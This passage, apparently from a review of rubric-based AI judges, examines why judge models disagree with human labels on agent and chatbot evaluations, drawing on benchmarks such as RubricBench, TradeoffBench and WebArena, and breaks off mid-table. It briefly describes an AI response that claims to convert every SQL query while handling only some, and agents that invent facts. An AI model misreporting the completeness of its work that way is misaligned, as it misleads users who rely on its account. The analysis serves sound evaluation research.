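Even with the human rubrics, the judges in RubricBench disagreed with the recorded preference on 15% to 27% of pairs. Not all of these disagreements are judge errors. On the 100 pairs that people also judged, people using the human rubrics disagreed with the recorded preference 8% of the time, compared with 17% for Gemini. Some of the recorded preferences may be debatable, and some of the human rubrics may have gaps.

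Zhang and colleagues describe several ways the judges went wrong, but don't count how often each occurred. In one, a judge notices that a response fails an essential requirement but treats the requirement as optional. For example, a user wanted to fix a program that places planets at random, and the rubric required a complete replacement for one of the program's functions. One response supplied the whole function and the other only a fragment. The judge wrote that the fragment failed the requirement, then chose it anyway because it came with a better explanation.

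A judge can also change how much each criterion counts. One rubric required a screenplay and a real NFL quarterback. The first response was a screenplay about an invented player. The second named a real player but put him in college football, and it wasn't a screenplay. The judge decided that both failed the quarterback requirement, then chose the first response because it met four of the five criteria. This gave an essential requirement no more weight than any other criterion. Judges also tended to pick a winner when the rubric called for rejecting both responses.

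In these cases the judge often marked the individual criteria correctly and made a mistake only when combining them. A developer can't see this from the final choice alone, so it helps to save the judge's mark for each criterion. If the marks are right but the choice is wrong, using a program to add up the marks might avoid the error.

A program needs a rule for adding up the results on each criterion, and RubricBench's rubrics have no weights. The annotators meant every criterion to be essential, but that doesn't settle which response should win when each fails a different one. In one example, both responses to a question about hydration met every criterion. The judge chose one because it "aligns more with healthy hydration practices", a standard that wasn't in the rubric. Zhang and colleagues list this as a judge error, but the judge had to pick a winner and couldn't do so from the rubric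 alone.

### When the rubric doesn't settle the winner

A rubric can have sensible criteria, and a judge can mark all of them correctly, without the marks determining which response is better. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with the question "How can I get to campus?" Response A says that the user can walk, which is free, or take the bus, which is faster for longer trips. Response B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four yes-or-no criteria, and the last two columns show two possible sets of weights:

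| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Score for A** | | | **0.70** | **0.30** |
| **Score for B** | | | **0.30** | **0.70** |

A wins under the first weighting, B wins under the second, and they tie under equal weights. The rubric doesn't specify which weights to use, so it can't determine a winner. People might still agree on one, for example because they know the user is in a hurry, but that preference isn't in the rubric.

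Pan and colleagues turn this into a general test. For each criterion, subtract B's score from A's, multiply the difference by the criterion's weight, and add up the results:

A's lead = sum of weight × (A's score − B's score)

The rubric supports A only if A's lead over B is positive for every set of weights the rubric allows, and supports B only if that lead is always negative. If the rubric requires only that every weight be positive, a response must be better on at least one criterion and worse on none for the rubric to support it.

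Ding's rubrics formally avoid the problem because they come with weights. But a model chooses those weights, and the ranking can depend on them. In the hotel example, the agent that booked the wrong dates scored 4.25 and the one that correctly reported a full hotel scored 3.20. Search precision had a weight of 0.25, while form completion and confirmation together had 0.45. If those two figures were swapped, with the same criteria and the same marks from the judge, the ranking would reverse, with the wrong booking scoring 3.65 and the correct report 4.00.

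Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to see what judges do when criteria conflict. It has 4,200 pairs of responses to simple questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, and five criteria that a program can check exactly. In 1,345 pairs, each response is better than the other on at least one criterion.

Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, only a list of which response had won each criterion. They told the models to name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and banned weights and majority votes. All six models were right on every pair with a clear winner and every exact tie. But when each response had won at least one criterion, they still named a winner, 81% of the time for GLM-4-9B and 9% to 26% for the other five. When the researchers swapped the two responses, 577 of these choices stayed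 with the same response, and all of them matched the banned majority vote.

These were judge errors because the models broke an explicit rule. Reasoning almost eliminated them. In a related test, three models with reasoning turned on named a winner in only 2 of 9,720 judgments about conflicting criteria.

But reasoning can't make up for a missing rule. The frontier model GPT-6.1-sol read the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. When the instructions didn't say how to resolve conflicts, it named one in 176 of 400 cases (44%). In 119 of those, it didn't state the assumption behind its choice, such as that correctness matters more than brevity. The two sets of instructions also asked for different answer formats, which may have contributed to the difference.

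If a rubric doesn't say which criteria matter more, the judge has to decide, and whether it agrees with people depends on whether it happens to share their priorities. When it disagrees with them, its marks and the criteria may both be correct.

Even with a complete rule, a judge can disagree with people if it marks the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues tested four reasoning models on 23 pairs from MultiPref, the dataset in which different raters' criterion scores often led to different winners. All four human raters agreed that each response in these pairs was better in some way, so the models, which had the explicit rule, should have named no winner. They named one in 36% to 86% of their valid answers. Each time, they applied the rule correctly to their own marks, but those marks differed from people's. The judge that noticed a missing function and ignored it made the opposite error.

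Adding weights settles more comparisons, but not always the way people would. In HUMAINE, another dataset, people judged two chatbots on four criteria and also chose an overall winner, in 30,425 comparisons. Without weights, the criteria settled 78.0% of the comparisons, and the result contradicted the person's choice in 0.9% of those where the person had picked a winner. Pan and colleagues then required each weight to be between 0.20 and 0.40, so a chatbot that is better on three criteria and worse on one wins. This settled another 2.5% of the comparisons, but 3.9% of these results contradicted the person's choice.

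## How disagreement cases are chosen and sorted

Swapping the rubric or the judge shows which of them causes most of the disagreement, but not what goes wrong in a particular attempt. To find that out, someone has to read the disagreement cases. They decide how far apart the judge's and human scores must be, sample attempts whose scores differ by more than that, assign each one a cause after reading it, and count the causes. Their choices can change the result.

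### Fifty cases from WebArena

Ding read 50 WebArena attempts on which the judge's score and the human score differed by more than one point on the scale from 1 to 5:

| Cause | Cases | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon goals: the judge gives too much credit for completing part of a long task | 16 | 32% | 21% to 46% |
| Implicit conventions: the judge overlooks a breach of a website's norms, such as its date format | 14 | 28% | 17% to 42% |
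| Ambiguous observations: stray HTML or error codes confuse the step scores | 12 | 24% | 14% to 37% |
| Human error, or a judge's verdict that can be defended | 8 | 16% | 8% to 29% |

Ding gives only the shares. The intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard calculation for proportions in small samples, and they overlap so much that the order of the causes is uncertain. If long-horizon goals and ambiguous observations were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 12 would occur 57% of the time. The equivalent figure for the largest and smallest groups, with 16 and 8 cases, is 15%. All three of the judge's problems appear to be fairly common, but the counts don't show which one a developer should fix first.

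The intervals also assume that Ding drew the 50 cases at random from a larger set. Ding doesn't report how many attempts exceeded the gap or how the 50 were chosen. If they were the clearest examples, attempts with more than one cause would be underrepresented. All 50 cases come from one benchmark. The mix of causes is probably different in ToolBench, where agents call online services instead of reading web pages.

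In the last group, Ding considers the human rater's judgment "arguably incorrect" and the judge's evaluation "defensible". But if an attempt is ambiguous, both scores can be defensible. Anyone correcting wrong labels in the data would need to separate out the ambiguous attempts, which may have no correct label.

Ding also doesn't mention a second person who sorted the cases independently, which matters because a single case can fit several causes. In Wang and colleagues' study of phone agents, an agent had to create a note with a given name and text in the app Markor. It typed both but never saved the note, and the judges passed the attempt. This case fits all three of the judge's problems on Ding's list: the agent completed only part of the task, the request didn't mention saving, and the screen looked much as it would have if the note had been saved. Two careful readers could therefore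 assign it to different causes, which would change the totals.

### A large gap is not always a ranking error

Choosing cases by the size of the gap finds attempts that the judge scored too high or too low. It doesn't necessarily find attempts that the judge ranked wrongly. Suppose people and two judges score the same two attempts:

| | Attempt A | Attempt B | Largest gap | Same order as people? |
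|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 3.6 | | |
| First judge | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Second judge | 3.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 | No |

With a cutoff of one point, both of the first judge's scores count as disagreement cases even though its ranking is right, while neither of the second judge's scores does even though its ranking is wrong.

A judge reverses the order of two attempts only if its two errors together are larger than the difference between the human scores, so at least one error must be larger than half that difference. A one-point cutoff is therefore certain to catch a reversal only if the human scores are at least two points apart. It can miss every reversal between attempts of similar quality, which are the hardest to rank.

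A judge that is generally stricter than people causes the opposite problem. In Ozturk Birim and colleagues' study of business advice, the judge's marks averaged about a point below the managers'. More than 40% of its marks would count as disagreement cases under this cutoff, many of them only because the judge was stricter. Subtracting the average difference before applying the cutoff would remove most of those. A developer who cares only about ranking can instead select pairs that the judge ranked in the wrong order and read both attempts.

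It also helps to read some attempts on which the judge and people agree. If stray HTML is just as common in those, finding it in a disagreement case is little evidence that it caused the disagreement.

### Most disagreements can be small

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the disagreements were in an ordinary sample of an agent's work. Its benchmark has 320 tasks, such as reconciling sales records and planning trips. A judge uses a generated rubric to score every turn of an attempt from 0 to 1 on four criteria: whether the agent pursues the right goal, works efficiently, uses the information it has and checks its results.

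Three experts marked 50 randomly chosen turns with the same rubrics, producing 200 pairs of scores. The judge differed from the experts' average by at most 0.2, or one level on the scale, in 87% of disagreements. Wu and colleagues conclude that most disagreements concern borderline cases rather than serious misjudgements. One point on Ding's scale is a quarter of its range, or 0.25 here, so Ding's cutoff would have excluded at least 87% of these disagreements.

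Some of the small disagreements may come from the scale itself. The paper describes five levels but lists six values for the experts, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. If two experts give 0.6 and the third gives 0.8, their average is 0.67, which isn't on the scale. The judge's published scores also include values the experts couldn't choose, such as 0.7 and 0.9. A judge can therefore differ slightly from the experts' average without having misjudged anything. Wu and colleagues don't report for how many of the 200 pairs the judge's score differed from that average at all.

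Small errors can change a ranking if they consistently favour one agent. Efficiency contributes up to 0.4 to the score for a turn, so marking an agent one level too low on efficiency on every turn would lower its process score by as much as 0.08. On tasks without images, the average process scores of the ten highest-ranked models range only from 0.583 to 0.670. An analysis limited to large gaps could miss the errors that decide the order of those models.

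The study also can't reveal a missing criterion, because the experts and the judge used the same rubrics. Ding's 50 cases can in principle reveal one, if the human raters noticed something the generated rubric left out.

### Two judge models with opposite errors

Wang and colleagues' judges gave only a pass or a fail, so there was no gap to measure. They instead chose attempts that at least four of five existing judging methods got wrong when run on the same language model. This excludes mistakes that come from the design of a single method. They did this separately for GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then read the task, the screenshots and the judges' reasons to assign one of seven causes:

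| Type of error | Cause | GPT-5-mini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a success | Relies too much on the last screenshot | 12 | 1 |
| Fails a success | Doesn't recognise a valid result | 9 | 4 |
| Fails a success | The change isn't visible in the screenshots | 7 | 1 |
| Fails a success | No screen confirms an important action | 2 | 1 |
| Passes a failure | Overlooks a condition in the task | 5 | 27 |
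| Passes a failure | Accepts part of the task as the whole | 5 | 27 |
| Passes a failure | Accepts a screen that only looks right | 8 | 17 |
| **Total** | | **48** | **78** |

In one attempt, the agent created the requested folder and then opened a different location. Judges that relied on the last screenshot didn't see the folder and marked the attempt as a failure. In another attempt, the user wanted the nearest car park, and the judges accepted one without checking whether another was closer.

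GPT-5-mini wrongly failed the attempt in 30 of its 48 disagreement cases, while Qwen wrongly passed it in 71 of its 78. Only 22 attempts appear in both groups. Accepting a partly completed task as complete accounts for 35% of Qwen's cases but 10% of GPT-5-mini's, so the 32% that Ding found for a similar cause could change considerably with a different judge model.

The judging method also affects whether a model seems strict or lenient. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5-mini, using the method from SPA-Bench (one of the phone benchmarks), wrongly passed about 65 attempts and wrongly failed about 22. The table shows the opposite pattern, and GPT-5-mini seems strict there largely because several of the other methods missed many successes. Qwen wrongly passed more attempts than it wrongly failed with all five methods, so its leniency depends less on the method.

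Requiring four methods to fail also leaves out many errors. The SPA-Bench method made about 87 mistakes with GPT-5-mini, and at least 39 of them were not among the 48 that Wang and colleagues sorted. The selected cases help identify weaknesses that the methods share, but a developer who uses only one method should sort that method's own mistakes.

To test whether different people would sort the cases the same way, Wang and colleagues had two raters independently assign causes to 30 cases. The raters agreed on 29, for a kappa of 0.96. The researchers attribute the agreement to categories that describe concrete, observable behaviour. The raters also knew whether each attempt had actually succeeded, which left only three or four possible causes to choose from. Even so, this is much better evidence of consistent sorting than a single person's count.

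### Sorting by what is wrong with the rubric

A judge that accepts a half-finished task may have ignored a good criterion or followed a bad one, so neither list of causes shows directly whether the rubric needs to change. Rosset and colleagues list faults they found in the rubrics themselves while developing their Universal Verifier.

One fault is called phantom criteria, meaning requirements that the user never set and the task doesn't need. One user asked for a live music event in Nashville and songs by its performers on Spotify. The rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The attempt earned 5 points out of 9 and failed. Without those three requirements, it earned 5 out of 6 and passed.

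Another fault in rubrics is penalizing an agent more than once for the same mistake. One task was to list the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the one with the longest surname. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. A rubric would penalize this mistake twice if it deducted marks for both the wrong name and the resulting wrong net worth. The Universal Verifier deducted marks only for the wrong name.

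Both faults make scores too low. On Ding's list, long-horizon goals and implicit conventions make scores too high, and no cause clearly covers a rubric that requires too much. The 50 cases may have included none like this, or Ding may have placed them in another group. A list of causes written before reading the cases therefore needs a category for anything that doesn't fit.

Rosset and colleagues don't count how often each fault occurred, but they roughly estimate that better rubric design produced about half of the verifier's improvement in kappa. They also list 24 more specific errors, such as inventing a fact or choosing the wrong product, but these are mistakes by agents. A judge can correctly assess an attempt that contains any of them, so counting them doesn't explain why judges disagree with people.

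### When the human label is in doubt

For all seven causes, Wang and colleagues assume that the human label is right. In one of their examples, an agent had to add a link to a profile, change the gender setting and make the account private. People labelled the attempt a success, but no screenshot shows the account being made private. Wang and colleagues count the judges' verdict of failure as a mistake, although the record doesn't show who was right. They suggest that the 22 attempts both models misjudged are ambiguous whichever model is used. Some of those attempts could also be mislabelled.

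Rosset and colleagues checked the human labels in AgentRewardBench. One expert reviewed 30 randomly chosen attempts that had ended within the step limit and that the benchmark's annotators had labelled successes. The expert rejected 8 of them, or 27%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 44%. Rosset and colleagues call this share of rejected success labels a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of real failures that are labelled successes.

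The expert was applying Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, so a rejected label isn't necessarily a mistake. In the one case they show, though, the original label looks like an error, because anyone can check it against the picture. The agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened a spring mattress listing whose picture was a phone screenshot.

Other differences come from different standards. Under Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, an agent fails if it buys the right product but adds a warranty nobody asked for. AgentRewardBench's annotators recorded side effects separately from success, so they could have labelled the same attempt a success with a side effect. Rosset and colleagues don't say how many of the eight rejections were errors and how many came from a stricter standard. The expert reviewed only attempts that the annotators had labelled successes,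 so the expert couldn't find any they had wrongly failed.

People make plain errors, particularly when most of an attempt looks right. One outside rater who worked with the Universal Verifier described a task about maps of Brooklyn neighbourhoods. The agent found the right page and the names of the maps, and the rater initially thought the attempt was close to correct. But the agent's final answer never gave the user the list.

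The original annotators can help distinguish labeling errors from differences in standards. A reviewer can show them the relevant screenshot or message, without the judge's verdict, and ask whether they still support their label. If they withdraw it, the label was probably an error and needs correcting. If they defend it because they interpret success differently, the developer has to decide which interpretation the scores should follow before counting the case against the judge. Whoever sorts the cases should not know which score came from the judge, because developers can too easily find their own system's verdict defensible.

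## Long-horizon goals and credit for partial completion

In 16 of Ding's 50 disagreement cases, the judge gave too much credit to an agent that had finished only part of a long task. The judge can score every step correctly and still rate a failed attempt highly because of how the system averages the steps.

### How good steps hide a failed task

Suppose an agent takes eight steps to book a hotel room. In the first seven, it searches for the right dates, chooses a suitable room and fills in the guest form, and the judge gives each step a 5. In the eighth, the agent leaves the page without confirming the booking, and the judge gives that step a 1. The judge is fully confident about every score.

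With Ding's default recency weight of 0.5, the mean is 4.37. The geometric mean is 4.09 and the minimum is 1. A person who asks only whether the agent booked the room would give a fail, which might well be a 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, more than three points below the default score.

The last step carries only 16% of the total weight here, and its share shrinks as attempts get longer. If an agent takes 50 steps and fails only at the last one, the default mean is 4.90.

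Ding's filter, which rejects any attempt that scores below 2.5 on a criterion, would accept the failed booking. The system averages each criterion's scores across steps before applying the filter, so the score of 1 is hidden in an average of 4.37. The filter works better when an agent does badly on one criterion throughout. Using the minimum step score instead would catch the failed booking, but it would also penalize mistakes that the agent had corrected.

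### Why changing the weights isn't enough

An obvious remedy is to make the last steps count for more. Ding tried five values of the recency weight, λ, and measured how well the scores then correlated with the experts' judgements. The third column shows what each value does to the failed booking:

| λ | Weight of last step relative to first | Score of the failed booking | r on WebArena | r on ToolBench |
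|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.50 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 4.44 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 4.37 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 4.22 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 3.89 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Agreement peaked at λ = 0.5 on both benchmarks and had fallen almost back to its starting level at λ = 2. Agents trained on the scores followed the same pattern, completing 27.8% of WebArena tasks at 0.5 and 24.8% at 2. Ding's explanation is that the final steps reveal more about whether the agent finished, but a very high weight discards information from the earlier steps. The 0.79 was measured with the filter on, so λ may also have affected r by changing which pairs the filter kept.

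No value of λ can replace a test of success, partly because the step that decides success isn't always the last. If the agent picks the wrong dates at the third step and does everything else perfectly, the booking is useless, but its mean is 4.56 at the default λ and 4.73 at a λ of 2. Raising λ therefore increases this failed booking's score, even though it lowers the other's.

Even when the last step decides the task, an average makes failure a matter of degree. A clumsy agent that earns a 3 at every step and books the room scores 3.00 whatever λ is. To rank it above the agent that never confirmed, λ would have to exceed about 4.8, which makes the last step count more than 120 times as much as the first. It is simpler to judge from the whole record whether the user got the room.

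### A process score beside an outcome label

The Universal Verifier, the judge that Rosset and colleagues built, addresses that question separately. Its process score is the number of points the agent earned divided by the number available, counting only the criteria that turned out to apply. When a user asked what a window seat costs on a direct flight from Singapore to Langkawi, the criterion for the seat price was worth 4 of the 13 points, but it would not have counted if there had been no direct flights.

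The yes-or-no outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, based on the user's main purpose. The verifier relies on the assumption that most users will forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for inventing a fact.

The process score and the outcome are meant to differ when something outside the agent's control, such as a login wall or an out-of-stock item, gets in the way. An agent that finds the right product, hits a login wall and reports it clearly earns full process marks and a failed outcome. An agent that gives up after one failed attempt also loses process marks, because it could have tried again. The Legoland attempt counts as a success only because the user asked to be told if the hotel was full. If the user had asked only for a booking, the same 16 steps would have earned a full process score and a failed outcome.

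A small mistake can also make the process and outcome results differ, although Rosset and colleagues present such obstacles as the only cause. The search for five chemistry jobs in Madison met no obstacle and scored 0.94 for process, but it failed because one job was in another town. Across three benchmarks and two agents, the share of attempts with a passing process score was 8 to 24 percentage points higher than the share with a successful outcome. The gap was widest for the GPT-5 agent on WebTailBench, where 63.5% of attempts passed on process and 39.9% succeeded. Reporting the process figure as a success rate would therefore overstate how often the agents succeeded.

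As with the wrong surname in the NSYNC task, the verifier tries to penalize an agent only once for an early error. It scores each later step on whether it was reasonable given what the agent believed at that point. Suppose a rubric has three criteria worth three points each, for identifying a neighbourhood, finding a hotel there and reporting its price. An agent whose only mistake was the neighbourhood would earn 6 out of 9 instead of 0.

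The score of 6 is more useful to a developer, who can see that the agent searches well but identifies places badly. However, it also gives more credit to an attempt that sends the user to the wrong part of town. Marking each criterion independently therefore makes over-crediting worse unless an outcome label records the failure.

### How well the two results match human labels

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with WebVoyager's judge and with WebJudge, which picks out the key points of a task before deciding. They used the 140 attempts that their in-house annotators had labelled and the 106 that the outside raters from Browserbase had labelled:

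| Labels | Measure | WebVoyager | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, in-house | Kappa | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| | Successes it failed | 24% | 33% | 32% |
| | Failures it passed | 45% | 22% | 1% |
| Outcome, Browserbase | Kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| | Successes it failed | 12% | 12% | 31% |
| | Failures it passed | 60% | 40% | 8% |
| Process, in-house | Kappa | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
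| | Successes it failed | 31% | 40% | 24% |
| | Failures it passed | 52% | 25% | 4% |
| Process, Browserbase | Kappa | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| | Successes it failed | 5% | 12% | 29% |
| | Failures it passed | 56% | 38% | 20% |

The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa in all four comparisons, mainly because it passes far fewer failed attempts. But it fails almost a third of the attempts that people consider successful. That is about the same share as WebJudge on the in-house outcomes and a much larger share than either of the other verifiers on the Browserbase outcomes.

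The process comparison is a little unfair to the other two judges, which each give a single verdict not designed to measure process. The Browserbase outcome labels also favour the verifier, because the raters gave them after seeing its verdict.

Only about one in six of the Browserbase attempts succeeded, so even a judge that passes 8% of failures accepts a fair number of failed attempts. The published figures imply that about 61% of the verifier's passes were real successes, compared with 29% of WebJudge's and 22% of WebVoyager's.

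Rosset and colleagues attribute the verifier's advantage to its design, since the other judges improved little or got worse when run on the same model, GPT-5.2. WebVoyager's kappa on the in-house outcomes rose from 0.31 to 0.43, while WebJudge's fell from 0.44 to 0.33. But both judges became much stricter. WebVoyager's judge passed 10% of the failures, down from 45%, and failed 44% of the successes, up from 24%.

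Another test kept the verifier's rubrics fixed and changed only the model that applied them. GPT-4o passed 34% of the failures, while GPT-5.2 passed none. But GPT-5.2 also failed 28% of the successes, compared with 14% for GPT-4o. GPT-5.2's strictness therefore explains much of why the verifier gives almost no false passes. The design still seems to help, because GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.54 with these rubrics, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge using the same model.

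*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that passing a failed attempt is the worst mistake a judge can make, and that this error matters more than overall agreement in deciding whether a judge is safe to deploy. That is convincing if someone will act on each verdict, but less so if the judge is used to rank agents. In Wang and colleagues' study of phone agents, a judge's recall was related to how well it ranked the agents, but its precision was not.

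### Judges that give too little credit

A judge can also be much harsher than people about work that partly meets a criterion. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. They then had 25 machine-learning experts compare its plans with those of the untrained model for 100 research goals. Each goal came from a published paper, from which a language model had also extracted ten rubric items. Three experts marked both plans for each goal against the items, and three judge models did the same. The ranges below cover the two sets of plans:

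| Judge | Agreed when experts marked an item satisfied | Agreed when experts marked it violated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31% to 34% | 96% to 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% to 49% | 89% to 91% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 22% to 29% | 95% to 98% |

The judges found nearly every fault that the experts found, and many more. Goel and colleagues think the judges found more because the experts tended to accept an item if the plan fulfilled it even partially.

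The experts' written instructions said the opposite, that they should be strict and reject an item if the plan had any weakness relevant to it. Seven guidelines spelled this out, covering for example whether that part of the plan was specific, justified and efficient. The judges had the same guidelines and had to list every one that the plan violated, so they may have followed the official standard more closely than the experts did. For each goal, an expert had to give 20 yes-or-no answers, each covering seven guidelines, in a 45-minute session that also included reading and comparing the plans. The experts are unlikely to have made all 140 checks.

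The difference in strictness didn't change which model ranked higher. The experts marked 73.8% of the items satisfied for the untrained model and 79.8% for the trained one. On the full test set of 685 goals, GPT-5 Thinking gave 18.1% and 23.2%, and the other two judges also put the trained model ahead. Because this compares only two models, it is weak evidence that strictness doesn't affect rankings.

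A yes-or-no item has no option for a plan that addresses a requirement badly, so each marker has to decide whether to answer yes or no. On the machine-learning goals, pairs of judges agreed fairly well on whether a plan did what an item required (kappa of 0.57 to 0.59), but much less on whether it had overlooked flaws (0.25 to 0.28). Recording the two answers separately would keep disagreement about flaws from obscuring the more dependable answer about whether the plan did what was required.

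### Which step earned the credit

Crediting single steps is also difficult because the judge has to find the right step. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, tested this on solutions to math problems. Their judge checked 664 rubric items across 100 solutions and named the step each item concerned, and two of the researchers independently did the same.

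The judge and the humans agreed on whether a solution met an item in 89.3% of cases (kappa 0.76). When both named a step for an item, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. Random variation in the judge's marking explains little of the disagreement over steps, because when the judge marked ten solutions ten times each, it named the same step 99.7% of the time. It was slightly less consistent about whether a solution met an item (98.3%), although it agreed with the humans more often on that question.

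These solutions had numbered steps, and other solutions to problems from the same collection averaged about five steps. An attempt at a web task can take 50 steps, many of them clicks that matter only because of what happens later, so 80.7% is probably optimistic for agents.

### When partial credit is right

A good argument for partial credit is that training a model on the final answer alone would discourage correct steps and encourage wrong ones. Xie and colleagues had a model check every step in about 1,000 solutions. It marked 49.9% of the steps as correct in solutions with a wrong answer, and 18.2% of the steps as wrong in solutions with a right answer. The check behind the 49.9% was somewhat lenient, because the model was told to assume that all earlier steps were correct. It therefore counted sound work built on a mistake as correct, as the Universal Verifier's process score does.

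A small model trained with step-level credit and a separate reward for the right answer averaged 72.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 69.0% when one rubric score covered the whole solution. Merging the two rewards lowered the average only to 72.1%, so most of the gain seems to come from crediting individual steps.

Partial credit also helps to compare agents that rarely finish. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, dropped its predecessor's pass-or-fail scoring because an agent that did nothing useful got the same score as one that missed only a final check. It now scores the computer's final state against about 27 checkpoints per task, whatever route the agent took, so sensible-looking steps that achieved nothing earn no credit. But if all the checkpoints counted equally, an agent that met 26 of 27 would score 0.96, even if the one it missed was sending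 the finished report.

*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) describes a sales-analysis task that agents attempted with and without a "skill", a package of instructions for such work. All four runs in two matched pairs failed, but partial credit was 0.478 higher with the skill in one pair and 0.278 lower in the other. Two pairs with opposite results can't settle whether the skill helps, but the partial scores give a developer differences to investigate, whereas a pass-or-fail score would be zero for all four runs.

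When one decision matters most in a task, a rubric can give it a large share of the score. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, the main decision and the required actions together carry 50% to 60% of the score on tasks without a conversation, compared with 16% for the deciding step in the failed hotel booking. The benchmark also reports the share of attempts that met every requirement, and the two measures can favour different models. On tasks with a conversation, when the model Opus did the grading, Gemini had the highest average score, by 0.005, while Opus completed the most attempts in full. Neither lead was statistically clear, so these results don't show that either model is better, but they are a reason to publish both figures.

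The meaning of partial credit depends largely on how useful the unfinished task is to the user. Someone who asks for five suitable jobs in Madison can still use a list of four. An unfinished hotel booking leaves the user without a room, so a rubric that gives it 4.37 is measuring how the agent worked rather than how useful the result was.

### Telling raters which question to answer

Two human raters can disagree in the same way that a judge and a person do. Suppose one agent works carefully but never confirms its booking, while another wanders through irrelevant pages and books the right room. A rater who marks the quality of the work may put the careful agent first, but one who marks the result has to put it second. A judge that matched one rater perfectly would reverse the other's order. If Ding's experts were judging results while the judge averaged over steps, then in some of the 16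 cases they were assessing different things, and improving the judge's reading would not remove those cases.

Raters therefore need to be told whether they are rating the process or the outcome. A project that needs both should collect both, so that process scores can be tested against process ratings and outcome labels against outcome ratings. People find process harder to judge. Before they saw the verifier's verdict, the Browserbase raters agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.57 on outcomes and 0.45 on process, so a judge is less likely to agree closely with them on process.

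The experts who were told to be strict about research plans showed that instructions alone may not be enough. The Browserbase raters had practised beforehand, yet one admitted to giving too much credit at first to work that "looked mostly correct". In one task, the user wanted a weekly house cleaner. The rater counted the weekly requirement as met because the agent had selected a filter for weekly cleaning on one site, but the agent's final recommendation came from another source, with no sign that the cleaner offered weekly visits. Raters would be less likely to make this mistake if, before marking an attempt a success, they had to point to the message or page that gave the user what they asked for.

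## Implicit conventions that the rubric leaves out

Suppose an agent enters the Legoland guest's checkout date, 2 November, as 02/11. An American travel site would treat that as 11 February. The user didn't mention the date format, because people who book on American sites take it for granted. A model that writes a rubric from the request alone can easily leave the format out too, and a judge may then accept 02/11 as the right date. Ding attributes 14 of the 50 disagreement cases to unstated conventions like this.

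A rubric can lack a necessary criterion or word it too loosely. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates both faults with answers that pass despite containing errors. Ding's hotel rubric requires the correct date but doesn't specify the format the site requires. A judge could still catch the mistake by applying American date conventions, so some of the 14 cases may be judge errors.

People learn other conventions when something goes wrong. One is to stay within an online service's limit on requests, which the generated rubrics in Ding's study sometimes left out. Someone whose program had never been blocked wouldn't think of this from reading a request to retrieve supply-chain data.

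Everyday requests also carry implicit requirements that a rubric can miss. In the guidelines for their human rubrics, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a walking tour for the elderly, which implies rest breaks and accessible routes. A rubric that checks only for interesting sights and a sensible order could give full marks to a tour with three flights of steps and nowhere to sit.

### Two honest answers that fail

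A missing convention can also reverse a ranking. Zhang and colleagues describe two requests for which the generated rubric favours the response that people rejected:

| Request | Response | Human rubric | Generated rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert every SQL query | Claims to handle every query but handles only some | Reject | Accept |
| | Says this is unrealistic and offers code for a defined subset | Accept | Reject |
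| Calculate savings, with no interest rate | Assumes 3% and calculates | Reject | Accept |
| | Asks for the rate | Accept | Reject |

In the first, a user wanted a Java program that would convert any SQL query into a MongoDB query. No program of reasonable size can cover every case, so the human rubric required the response to state this limit, define which queries the program supports, and supply working code for those.

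The generated rubric treated "all the cases" as a requirement that a response could meet. It also required a particular software library and code structure, neither of which the user had mentioned. The judge failed the honest response for being incomplete but accepted the other response, which was also incomplete but claimed to be complete.

The second request was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". A single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in 30 years at 3% a year, or about 519,000 at 5%. If the user meant 120,000 every year, the total at 3% is about 5.7 million. The human rubric required the response to notice the missing information, ask for it, and avoid calculating from guesses. The generated rubric checked whether the arithmetic was right for whatever rate the response had assumed, so the response that asked a question contained no result to mark.

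Both generated rubrics are based on the assumption that a good response delivers what the user literally asked for. This is usually true, so the mistake is easy to miss when reading the criteria.

The human rubric for the savings question is also debatable. A response that showed the results at 3% and 5%, labelled them as examples and asked for the real rate would break the rule against calculating from guesses, yet many users might find it the most helpful response.

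### Requests that a model should refuse

The gap between generated and human rubrics is largest when the right response is to refuse. This table shows how often two judges chose the response that people preferred in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, using one method of generating rubrics:

| Type of request | Gemini 3 Flash, own rubric | Gemini 3 Flash, human rubric | DeepSeek-v3.2, own rubric | DeepSeek-v3.2, human rubric |
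|---|---|---|---|---|
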